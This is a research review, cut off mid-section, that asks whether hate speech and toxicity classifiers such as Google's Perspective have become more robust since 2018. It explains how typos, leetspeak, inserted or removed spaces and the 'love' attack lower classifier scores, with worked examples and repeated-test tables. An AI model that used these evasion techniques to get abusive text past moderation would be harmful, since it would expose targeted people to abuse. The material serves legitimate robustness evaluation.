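# Have hate speech detection models become more robust since 2018? Evidence from repeated adversarial evaluations

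## What is a toxicity classifier, and how can altered spelling defeat it?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores or labels text as abusive. Large websites use classifiers to do the first sorting of comments because they receive more than their staff can read. Classifiers that look specifically for attacks on groups of people, such as religious or ethnic minorities, are called hate speech detectors. In 2017 and 2018, researchers showed that typing errors, digits in place of letters and misplaced spaces could hide abuse from hate speech detectors and other toxicity classifiers while leaving it readable to people. Classifiers have changed a great deal since then, but good results on normally spelled text do not show whether they have become harder to fool in this way.

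### From text to label

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and plans to close at the end of 2026. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The sample comment in Google's developer guide, *Get started with Perspective API*, receives a score of 0.9. The classifier scores only the text, without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before.

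To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a text is flagged. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used a threshold of 0.5, while *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, used 0.75. A comment that scores 0.6 would therefore be labelled toxic in the first study but not in the second.

Researchers also disagree about what a Perspective score means. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), three to ten people rated each comment in Perspective's training data, and the share who called it toxic became its label, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic was labelled 0.6. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) accordingly takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE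 API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of comments in which half were toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real forum.

We can estimate how much this matters with Bayes' rule. Suppose a score of 0.7 corresponds to exactly a 70% probability of toxicity on the half-toxic collection, or odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score implies odds of 7 to 27, or a probability of about 21%. This assumes that toxic comments look the same in both places, and that harmless ones do too. The score still works for ranking comments, but it is a poor guide to how many of the flagged ones are toxic.

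### Toxic, offensive, hateful

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who rated the training comments used a looser standard, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive someone away.

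*SMARTER* (2025) collects the definitions behind several datasets. One of them defines offensive language by both wording and intent, as rude, hurtful, derogatory, obscene or insulting language used to upset or embarrass people.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult the group's members. They deliberately excluded much offensive language from this definition, and sorted tweets into three categories: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither.

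"You are an idiot" is toxic and offensive, but it is not hate speech, because it attacks one person and not a group. Hate speech can also contain no rude words, and some datasets have a separate label for coded or indirect disparagement of a group. A toxicity classifier and a hate speech detector can therefore disagree about a comment when both are working correctly. Altered spelling works the same way on a mild insult as on a hateful one, so the mild insult is enough to show how it affects a classifier.

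### Four ways to cut up a text

Before scoring a text, a classifier has to split it into units and turn each unit into numbers. The size of these units varies between models.

- **Words.** The model keeps a list of the words in its training data. Any other word becomes a placeholder that means "unknown".
- **Character sequences.** The model works with letters, often as short overlapping runs (n-grams). Two of the detectors that Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, put to the test used runs of one to five characters.
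- **Subword tokens.** Most transformer models, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and today's large language models, read words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer does the cutting. Common words usually have an entry of their own, and the tokenizer builds rarer ones from pieces. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) describes this as a compromise: whole words need a huge vocabulary, single characters make very long sequences.
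- **Bytes.** These are the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte, an accented letter or an emoji takes several. No text falls outside the vocabulary.

The table shows what happens to the word "idiot", from "You are an idiot", in all four cases. The character column gives how many of the word's 15 runs of one to five letters remain. The subword splits are illustrative, since every tokenizer has its own vocabulary. A "##" marks a fragment that continues a word.

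| Version | Words | Letter runs left | Subword tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: idiot | idiot | 15 of 15 | idiot | 105 100 105 111 116 |
| Typo: idoit | unknown | 6 of 15 | ido, ##it | 105 100 111 105 116 |
| Leetspeak: 1d10t | unknown | 2 of 15 | 1, ##d, ##10, ##t | 49 100 49 48 116 |
| Inserted space: id iot | two other words | 9 of 15 | id, io, ##t | 105 100 32 105 111 116 |
| Removed spaces: youareanidiot | one unknown word | 15 of 15 | you, ##are, ##ani, ##dio, ##t | the original five, with no space (32) before them |

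The word model performs worst, and a simplified version shows why. It adds one weight per word to a baseline, then uses the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to convert the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1. If the baseline is −2, "idiot" has a weight of 4 and the other three words have a weight of 0, the sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. Misspelling the insult makes the model treat it as an unknown word. If the placeholder for unknown words also has a weight of 0, the sum falls to −2 and the score to 0.12, although the meaning of the sentence is unchanged. Removing all the spaces turns the whole comment into a single unknown word, so the score depends entirely on whatever weight the placeholder acquired in training.

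Letter runs degrade more gradually. Swapping two letters to make "idoit" keeps all the single letters of "idiot" and one pair ("id"), but no run of three or more. Doubling a letter does less harm: "idiiot", which Hosseini and colleagues tried in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), keeps 11 of the 15 runs in "idiot". Removing spaces destroys only the runs that include a space, which is a real loss if the model used them to recognise where words begin and end.

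Subword tokens fall between whole words and single characters. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats with the rest. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), it splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e", which have nothing to do with nature. Different tokenizers also split the same misspelling differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists three tokenizers' results for "doctro", which are "doc" and "##tro", "doct" and "ro", and "do", "ct" and "ro". Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, use the term "shattering" for the way one changed character makes the tokenizer split the whole word again, so that the damage spreads well beyond that character.

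A misspelling does not always break a word into meaningless pieces. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example "robustnesss", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", keeping the part that carries the meaning. A tokenizer that learned its vocabulary from ordinary web pages may also have a single entry for a very common typo such as "teh", and so not split it at all.

Spaces also affect subword models, because many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with a space before it and the same word without one. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) gives the example of "PlayStation", which is one token after a space and two tokens without it. Removing spaces can also cause the longest-match rule to form a token that crosses the old word boundary, such as "##ani" in the table above, which includes the first letter of the insult.

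A model that reads text as bytes doesn't break a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces. Spelling "idiot" as "1d10t" changes three of the five bytes and leaves the other two as they were. But the model still has to learn that 49 100 49 48 116 means the same as 105 100 105 111 116, because the byte values don't reflect the resemblance a reader sees between 1 and i.

### The attacker

These weaknesses matter only if someone can exploit them, so a test has to state what the attacker can do. Gröndahl and colleagues assume an attacker who has complete control over the text, wants hateful text to pass as ordinary, and cannot see inside the model. Anyone with an account on a website is in roughly this position. An attacker who could see the model's internals could calculate which letters to change. That attack is harder to withstand, but such access is less common.

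The attacker must also keep the message readable to people. Gröndahl and colleagues chose their alterations with this in mind. Their typos leave the first and last letters of a word alone, because psychologists have found that readers rely on those more than on the middle. Their digits resemble the letters they replace. Removing spaces slows reading, but changing only the spaces in an English sentence seldom produces a different sentence, so readers can recover the original with some effort. How much effort is too much is a judgement call, but a test that counts unreadable gibberish as a successful evasion overstates the attack's success.

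A character-level attack changes letters, digits or spaces in ways that people can still read but that may mislead a classifier. Of the four alterations in the table, typos and leetspeak change the characters of a word, while inserted and removed spaces change its boundaries. Adding harmless words is a different kind of attack because it leaves the original spelling alone, though the "love" attack of 2018 combined the two by removing all spaces and appending the word "love". Later papers list more types of alteration. The dataset in *ContiGuard* (2026) has nine, including special characters scattered through the text, and *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) sorts Korean disguises into five categories, including spellings that keep the pronunciation and changes to spacing.

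An attacker who sees that a comment has been removed can also reword it and try again. Adaptive attacks like this are chosen or adjusted in response to a particular model or defence, so a fixed list of altered texts does not reproduce them.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a tester has 100 hateful texts and 900 harmless ones, runs a detector on them, then alters the hateful texts and runs it again.

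| Texts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hateful, original spelling | 80 | 20 |
| 100 hateful, altered spelling | 30 | 70 |
| 900 harmless | 45 | 855 |

*Recall* is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. It falls from 0.80 before the attack to 0.30 after it. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. It stays at 0.05 (45 of 900) because the attack does not alter the harmless texts.

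Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful. Here the attack lowers it from 80 of 125, or 0.64, to 30 of 75, or 0.40. *Hate-class F1* is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either is low. It falls from 0.71 to 0.34.

The *attack success rate* is the share of initially detected hateful texts that the detector misses once they are altered. If the 30 texts it still flags are all among the original 80, then it missed 50 of those 80, a success rate of 62.5%. The 20 texts it missed from the start are not counted.

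*AUC* is calculated from the scores themselves, so it cannot be worked out from this table. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one hateful and one harmless text, in which the hateful text has the higher score, with ties counted as half. There are 90,000 such pairs here, so an AUC of 0.95 means that 85,500 are in the right order. Random guessing would give 0.5. Because AUC does not depend on a threshold, an attack can push every hateful score below the threshold without changing the AUC, as long as the hateful text in each pair still scores higher wherever it did before.

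### What "more robust" can mean

Two hypothetical detectors are scored on a measure such as hate-class F1. Detector A scores 0.90 on the original texts (its clean score) and 0.60 on the altered ones (its attacked score). Detector B scores 0.60 and 0.50. Which is more robust?

Detector A is more robust if we compare scores under attack, and a forum moderator should prefer it, but detector B is more robust if we compare drops, because it loses 0.10 and A loses 0.30. Altıntaş and colleagues divide the drop by the clean score, which gives 33% for A and 17% for B. The retention ratio, which is the attacked score divided by the clean score, expresses the same information as 67% and 83%. Absolute and relative drops can also rank detectors differently. A weak detector that falls from 0.30 to 0.22 loses fewer points than B but a larger share of its clean score. Similarly, Tao and colleagues note that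 two models can lose different absolute amounts and still decline along the same curve once each score is divided by that model's clean score. A small drop may therefore mean that a model handles odd spelling well, or that its clean score was already low.

Neither measure covers resistance to attacks that the detector has not seen before. Developers often add altered examples to the training data, which is called adversarial training. This should work well against a fixed leetspeak scheme, because the same letter always becomes the same digit and the model can learn the altered words. Inserted spaces are harder to cover, because a word of *n* letters can be split in *n* − 1 places. Ten five-letter words, each split once, allow 4^10, or about a million, versions of one comment, which is too many for a training set to include. A detector may therefore have a high attacked score and a small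 drop on the alterations it was trained on, but fail on a new one. To check for this, a tester has to keep at least one kind of alteration out of the training data, and even then the test covers only the kinds the tester thought of.

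## How easily were the classifiers of 2018 defeated?

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues misspelled a few toxic sentences by hand, and Perspective's scores fell. A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua tried the same idea on a larger scale. They rebuilt detectors from four recent papers, wrote programs that altered hateful texts automatically, and measured how well the detectors still found them. *Hate Speech Detection*, the master's thesis of team member Pajola (2018), also describes the experiments and includes some details that the shorter paper leaves out.

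### Seven detectors

The four papers supplied five model designs. The team trained one of them on three datasets, which gave seven combinations of model and dataset. Two of the seven took sequences of characters as input, and the other five took words.

| Dataset | Texts | Hateful | Other | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Wikipedia comments | 13,590 personal attacks | 102,274 | Logistic regression and multilayer perceptron, both on characters |
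| T1 | Tweets | 1,430 | 19,190 offensive, 4,163 neither | Logistic regression on words |
| T1* | The tweets in T1 | 1,430 | 23,353 | CNN+GRU |
| T2 | Tweets | 5,013 racist or sexist | 10,796 | CNN+GRU and LSTM |
| T3 | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 414 | 2,021 | CNN+GRU |

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected the Wikipedia comments for *Ex Machina* and had at least ten people judge each one. Only about 1% of a random sample were personal attacks, so the researchers added comments by users Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks. A personal attack need not target a group, so the two Wikipedia models are better described as toxicity classifiers than as hate speech detectors in the strict sense.

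Logistic regression adds up one weight per feature, as in the earlier calculation for "You are an idiot", except that the Wikipedia version uses runs of letters as features. A multilayer perceptron passes the same features through several layers of simple units, which lets it use combinations of features. The extra layers made little difference here, as Pajola found that the two models gave the same answer for 98.85% of the test comments. Their agreement under attack is therefore little more evidence than one model's result would be.

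The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent neural networks, which process a text in order and retain information from earlier in the text. In the CNN+GRU model, a convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns of neighbouring words, and the GRU then processes those patterns in sequence.

Some of these detectors were weak before anyone attacked them. According to Pajola, the CNN+GRU model on T1* recognised only 31% of the hateful tweets in their original spelling. The LSTM's creators reported an F1 score of 0.93 when they combined it with decision trees, but the team testing it could not reproduce that figure with the released code, so they used the LSTM alone, which reached about 0.81.

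### Six automatic alterations

The programs altered only the hateful texts in each test set, so the number of false alarms stayed the same and every drop in hate-class F1 came from hateful texts that the model no longer caught. The design therefore doesn't test whether a detector flags harmless comments because they are badly typed.

Two attacks changed the letters of words. The typo program swapped two letters in a word to mislead the classifier, and the result had to get past a spell checker and stay readable. To keep words readable, the program swapped letters in the middle. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, had recorded the eye movements of 30 students reading sentences with swapped letters. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute, but slowed to 227 when the swaps were inside words, 189 when they were at the ends and 163 when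 they were at the beginnings. That experiment swapped adjacent letters, whereas Gröndahl and colleagues' program preferred letters that were close together but not always adjacent, so some of its typos may have been harder to read.

The leetspeak program replaced five letters, each with a fixed lookalike digit.

Two other attacks changed word boundaries. One split each content word in two at a random point, leaving small words such as "the" intact. The other deleted every space.

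The last two attacks left the original text intact and added 10 to 50 random words at the end. One used common English words, which an attacker can choose without knowing anything about the detector. The other used words from the harmless part of the detector's training data, so the attacker would have to know or guess what that data contained.

### What happened to the scores

Six attacks on seven detectors gave 42 results. The table lists hate-class F1 before and after each attack.

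| Model, dataset | Original | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters, W | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Perceptron, characters, W | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, words, T1* | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
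| CNN+GRU, words, T2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, words, T3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, words, T2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression, words, T1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Logistic regression on characters kept much more of its score under attack than the CNN+GRU model on T2, although they started almost level at 0.75 and 0.76. Typos reduced logistic regression to 0.60 (80% of its original score) and CNN+GRU to 0.27 (36%). Leetspeak reduced them to 0.61 (81%) and 0.09 (12%), and removing spaces reduced them to 0.54 (72%) and 0.00 (0%).

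An F1 score doesn't show how many hateful texts a classifier missed, but for one model the number can be calculated. Pajola's test set for T1 contained 164 hateful tweets, and logistic regression on words had a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.45 for the hateful class, so it caught about 93 of them and wrongly flagged about 114 other tweets. Since the 114 false alarms did not change, an F1 of 0.30 after typos means it caught about 49 hateful tweets. By the same arithmetic, it caught about 27 with inserted spaces, 6 with leetspeak and 1 or 2 with all spaces removed.

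Leetspeak did more damage than typos to every word model, probably because it could change more words. The typo program could not alter words of fewer than four letters, whereas leetspeak changed words of any length that contained one of the five letters it replaced.

Deleting spaces hurt the character-based logistic regression model more than typos or leetspeak did, while inserting spaces had no effect. This is surprising because deleting spaces destroys only the letter runs that include a space, so it should have been the mildest of the spelling attacks on character models. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that these models rely heavily on the runs at the beginnings and ends of words. This would fit one of Pajola's examples, in which the model gave "You are a child" a 0.92 probability of being toxic, apparently because it had learned to associate the run "you a" with abuse. That run includes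 a space, so it would not appear in "youareachild".

Of the six attacks, adding words harmed the character models most, reducing their scores to between 0.47 and 0.50. It barely affected logistic regression on T1, the only model with three categories. Most non-hateful tweets in T1 are offensive, and common English words are poor evidence that a tweet is offensive, so adding them did not push hateful tweets into that category. T1* contains the same tweets but merges the offensive and harmless ones, and there the attack reduced the CNN+GRU model's score to 0.04. The two models also differ in design, so merging the categories may not fully explain the difference in their results.

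Pajola also tested whether more accurate detectors are more robust. He trained a series of classifiers with increasingly deep decision trees on the Wikipedia comments, then attacked them by adding common words to the hateful test texts. Classifiers with deeper trees did better on the original texts but worse under attack. The attack had no effect on the classifier with the shallowest trees, which was also the least accurate on the original texts. This was a small experiment with one kind of model and one attack, but it is a reason not to assume that classifiers that do better on unaltered texts are also more robust.

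### Characters or Wikipedia?

The study's best-known finding is the gap between the two character models and the five word models. It fits an earlier suspicion of Wulczyn and colleagues, whose models did slightly better on normal comments with character runs than with words. They thought this was because character runs handle variant spellings better, and such spellings are common in swear words.

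But the character and word models also differed in their training data. Both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments, and all five word models were trained on tweets. The comments had a mean length of 84, against about 20 for the tweets, presumably counted in words, and the Wikipedia dataset was several times larger than any of the others. Wulczyn and colleagues had also trained word versions of both character models on the same comments. Attacking those would have isolated the effect of using characters instead of words, but Gröndahl and colleagues kept only the character versions because they scored better on unaltered text.

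The dataset mattered. With inserted spaces, the same CNN+GRU design kept an F1 of 0.43 when trained on T2 but only 0.08 when trained on T3, a much smaller dataset. None of the two-class models performed well on another dataset, even without an attack. But the choice of dataset alone is unlikely to explain the zeros, because a word model that receives a comment without spaces has no words to work with, whatever it was trained on.

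Differences among the word models are less clear. On T2, the LSTM scored higher than CNN+GRU under typos (0.40 against 0.27) and leetspeak (0.19 against 0.09). CNN+GRU had a clear advantage only when the attack added words. Gröndahl and colleagues report these scores but write that CNN+GRU withstood all attacks on T2 better than the LSTM did.

### How the "love" attack works

The best-known attack in the study deletes all the spaces in a text and adds the word "love" at the end. Aalto University's press release about the study, *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for 'love'*, gives the example of "I hate you", which got past detection as "Ihateyou love".

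A word model treats a comment without spaces as one unknown word, so the label depends on what the model has learned about its placeholder for such words. The CNN+GRU model trained on T3 associated the placeholder with harmless text, so deleting the spaces was enough to evade detection. Another model might associate it with abuse if many abusive comments in its training data contained unknown words. The added word is meant to counteract that association.

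The toy model from earlier, which has a baseline of −2 and a weight of 4 for "idiot", can illustrate the steps. Suppose its placeholder for unknown words has a weight of 3, so these words raise the score, and "love" has a weight of −1.5. The threshold is 0.5.

| Text | Sum | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | −2 + 4 = 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| You are an idiot love | −2 + 4 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
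| Youareanidiot | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Youareanidiot love | −2 + 3 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 | No |

Neither deleting the spaces nor adding "love" is enough alone, but together they bring the comment below the threshold. The effect would be greater in a longer comment, because deleting the spaces could replace several insults with one placeholder, leaving "love" as one of only two tokens.

This attack reduced the scores of the five word-based models to 0.00 or 0.01. Character-based logistic regression fell to 0.52 and the perceptron to 0.55. The attack also lowered Perspective's toxicity scores.

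Adding "love" contributed almost nothing to these results. Deleting the spaces had already reduced the word models' scores to 0.00 or 0.01 and the character models' scores to 0.54 and 0.56. The extra word lowered the character models' scores by only another 0.02 and 0.01. One short word adds few letter sequences to a long comment. Gröndahl and colleagues chose "love" by intuition and expected more friendly words to do more damage to character models, which is plausible given the effect of adding 10 to 50 words.

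The scores in their results table for this attack must be F1 scores for the hateful class alone, although the caption describes them as macro-averaged F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. On T2, where 68% of the texts are harmless, a model that labelled everything harmless would have an F1 of 0 for the hateful class and 0.81 for the harmless one, which gives a macro-average of 0.41. Pajola calculated this floor for all the datasets, and it ranges from 0.29 to 0.49, so a score of 0.00 is possible only for the hateful class by itself. Pajola's thesis also labels the same attacked scores as hate-class F1. They can therefore be compared with the scores for the six separate attacks. The paper and the thesis give different clean scores for four of the word models, such as 0.78 and 0.69 for CNN+GRU on T3, but the attacked scores are so close to zero that the difference doesn't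 matter.

### Should a friendly word count at all?

Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the success of added words points to a mistake in how researchers had set up the task. A text that contains hate is hateful whatever else it contains, so adding friendly material to a hateful comment does not make it ordinary. But a classifier weighs the evidence for each class over the whole text and picks the class with more. In their terms, it responds to the prevalence of hateful material when it should respond to its presence. Spammers had already exploited the same weakness by padding their messages with words that spam filters associate with legitimate mail.

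They suggest looking only for signs of hate and ignoring everything else, for instance with a list of keywords. Adding "love" to a text would not fool such a list, but it would flag many innocent people. The roughly 25,000 tweets in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* all contained terms from a lexicon of hate speech, yet a majority of the human raters called only 5% of them hateful. A plain keyword list also misses misspelled keywords, so it would solve the problem of added words but make the problem of altered spelling worse.

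The asymmetry also holds only when the added words are unrelated to the rest of the comment. When a comment quotes an insult to condemn it, the other words should change the classification. A detector needs to distinguish relevant context from padding, which neither a keyword list nor any of the seven models could do reliably.

### Readers, newer models and other languages

Gröndahl and colleagues did not measure whether people could still read the altered texts. They state that "none of our tests involved human subjects" and rely on earlier psychology research for typos and leetspeak. For leetspeak they cite *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, in which Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras found that people recognised a word faster when a hidden leetspeak word came just before it. This is evidence that the brain can treat such digits as letters, but the finding concerns single words, not whole posts.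 Rayner and colleagues mention an older experiment in which replacing letters inside words with similar-looking ones doubled reading time.

Reading experiments have found that deleting the spaces between words slows readers by roughly 40 to 70%. That may be acceptable in a tweet, but an 84-word Wikipedia comment without spaces takes much more effort to read, and many readers might give up. Some of the drop in the character models' performance may therefore come from texts that would also have failed to get their message across to readers.

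The study also came just before a change in technology. None of the seven detectors was a transformer, and BERT appeared only in October 2018, the month the team presented their results. The closest model they tried was ULMFiT, an LSTM that learns general English from Wikipedia articles before adapting to a particular task. On the original tweets, it had macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80 on three datasets, below the team's baselines of 0.66, 0.84 and 0.86. Pajola dropped it because it needed too much computing power, so the team never attacked it.

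All the texts were in English, which has spaces between almost all words. German compounds are written as one word, so German detectors have to handle long, rare strings even when the spelling is correct. Wunderlin (2022) later used the same method to try character-level attacks on two German detectors.

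## Did Google's Perspective improve when the same sentences were tested again?

In 2017, 2018 and 2022, three separate teams ran the same nine toxic sentences through Perspective. This is a very small test, but reusing the sentences shows change over time more directly than comparing scores from different detectors on different datasets.

### A free service with a hidden model

Perspective launched in February 2017. Newspapers including *The New York Times* and *El País* adopted it (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020, *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*). It eventually covered 18 languages and, at its peak, handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 83 of which tested it as a detector.

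Outsiders know little about how Perspective worked at any given time. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) says that the early models took words as input, which would make them vulnerable to misspelling. Jigsaw updated the service many times, usually without announcing which model was in use. Testing it was easy, though, because anyone could type a sentence into the demonstration website and see its score at once.

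### Three tests of nine sentences

Hosseini and colleagues ran the first test on 24 February 2017, the month Perspective launched. They chose nine toxic comments from the samples on its demonstration website, which covered climate change, Brexit and the US election. They then altered the insulting words by hand, doubling or swapping letters, putting dots inside words or spacing the letters out. The toxicity scores had ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 before the changes and ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 afterward.

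In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues entered the same altered sentences again and got scores of 0.38 to 0.94. They concluded that Perspective had been updated and now handled such text better. When they then used their own "love" attack, all nine scores dropped below 0.40. At the time, Perspective labelled comments below that level "unlikely to be considered toxic".

The third test is a side experiment in a bachelor's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (Wunderlin, 2022). Wunderlin had found that simple alterations still worked well on German detectors, and wondered whether detectors in general had failed to improve or only the German ones lagged behind. Wunderlin therefore repeated the "love" attack on the nine sentences in English and in German translation. The attacked English sentences scored between 0.36 and 0.64.

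The table gives the English scores from all three tests, with the longer sentences shortened.

| Sentence | 2017 original | 2017 hand-altered | 2018 original | 2018 hand-altered | 2018 "love" | 2022 original | 2022 "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climate change is happening … you're an idiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2. They're stupid, it's getting warmer … | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
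| 3. They are liberal idiots who are uneducated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 4. idiots. backward thinking people … | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 5. They are stupid and ignorant with no class | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 6. It's stupid and wrong | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 7. If they voted for Hilary they are idiots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
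| 8. Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 9. Screw you trump supporters | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| **Mean** | **0.85** | **0.14** | **0.94** | **0.72** | **0.34** | **0.81** | **0.53** |

Results for the hand alterations can be compared between 2017 and 2018, and results for the "love" attack between 2018 and 2022. No single attack covers the whole period, so the two comparisons should be interpreted separately.

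### From 2017 to 2018

Perspective appears to have improved a lot on the hand-altered sentences. Their mean score was 16% of the originals' mean in 2017 and 76% in 2018.

Part of this gain may come from how Hosseini and colleagues made their alterations. They describe an attacker who tries one change after another until the score drops, so theirs was an adaptive attack on the model of February 2017. They also report that the model was "somewhat robust" to random alterations of toxic words. The nine altered sentences are therefore ones that happened to beat that model. Any other model would probably do better on them, even if it were just as easy to fool with alterations chosen for it. Gröndahl and colleagues reran the old alterations as a fixed list and did not search for new ones in the same way.

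The altered sentences had also been public for more than a year by then. Jigsaw could have added them, or other misspellings of the same insults, to its training data. The demonstration website invited users to correct scores they disagreed with, and by default the service stored the comments people sent to it. The test therefore cannot rule out that Perspective had learned these particular spellings, though this does not prove that it had.

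The 2018 scores also varied with the type of alteration. The five sentences altered only with dots inside words averaged 0.61, while the other four, which had doubled, swapped or spaced-out letters, averaged 0.86. Doubling or swapping letters leaves a single misspelled word of a kind that also appears in ordinary comments, so a model can learn it. A dot inside a word may split it into two fragments, and people rarely type a dot there by accident.

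A January 2018 paper by Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano provides a check with new alterations of 24 comments from the same website, including at least sentences 5 and 7 from the table. For each comment, a program made 1,000 random variants with lighter alterations and 1,000 with heavier ones, using lookalike characters, inserted symbols and repeated letters. It altered only the toxic words, which it identified by scoring every word separately with Perspective.

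Nearly all the original comments scored close to 1.0. Sentence 7 had scored 0.90 in February 2017, so Jigsaw had apparently changed the model already. Yet the altered variants averaged below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter setting and 22 at the heavier one. At a threshold of 0.75, the altered variants of all but one comment would, on average, have escaped detection.

These alterations were heavier than the ones Hosseini and colleagues typed by hand, and Jigsaw may have updated the model again before Gröndahl and colleagues used it. But the results make it hard to conclude from nine retested sentences that Perspective could handle altered spelling in general.

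### From 2018 to 2022

The "love" attack is better for comparing years because it applies the same rule to every sentence. Between 2018 and 2022, the mean score under attack rose from 0.34 to 0.53. All nine scores rose, although the score for sentence 6 rose by only 0.01.

All nine original sentences scored lower in 2022, and their mean fell from 0.94 to 0.81. The attack lowered the mean score by 0.61 points in 2018 and by 0.28 in 2022. Of that 0.33-point difference, 0.20 comes from higher scores under attack and 0.13 from lower scores on the original sentences. Looking only at the size of the drop would therefore overstate the improvement in the attacked scores by about two-thirds.

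Perspective's scores also fell on other texts. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when a large collection of texts was sent back to Perspective in February 2023, the average toxicity score was 34% lower than in 2020. Scores for the nine sentences had fallen 14% since 2018. If scores had fallen generally, 0.53 in 2022 was a higher score relative to other comments than it would have been in 2018, and the improvement would be larger than the raw scores suggest.

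The pattern of the scores after the attack is better evidence of a real change than their mean. In 2018, four scores were 0.35, four were 0.37 and one was 0.15. Hosseini and colleagues noticed in 2017 that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 0.34. A word-based model would produce such similar scores because the attack turns every comment into one unknown word and "love". Eight of the nine scores from 2018 were probably little more than a default value for text the model could not process.

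In 2022 the scores no longer clustered in this way. Wunderlin had seen a default value in the main experiment, which used a different Perspective score, but found no default value here. Sentence 6 scored lowest both in its original form and under attack, and sentence 7 scored at or near the top both times. The two rankings matched only loosely, since sentence 8 tied with sentence 7 for the highest original score but had the second-lowest score under attack. Still, the scores varied with the comment, so the model was probably detecting some of the content despite the missing spaces.

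It is impossible to tell how much better Perspective became at recognising insults, because no one ran harmless sentences through the same attack, though nine would have been enough for a first check. If "The weather is nice today" had also scored about 0.5 without its spaces and with "love" at the end, Perspective would have learned to give higher scores to strange text without getting any better at recognising insults. This is a serious possibility, since removing the spaces caused many false alarms in Wunderlin's main experiment.

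### The verdict depends on the threshold

Wunderlin's thesis concludes that Perspective had become "significantly more robust" since 2018, noting that the attack now pushed only one English sentence below 0.4. The 0.4 threshold comes from Gröndahl and colleagues, but by 2022 Perspective's own demonstration used a threshold of 0.7 to label a comment toxic. The next table shows how many of the nine altered sentences score at or above each of three thresholds.

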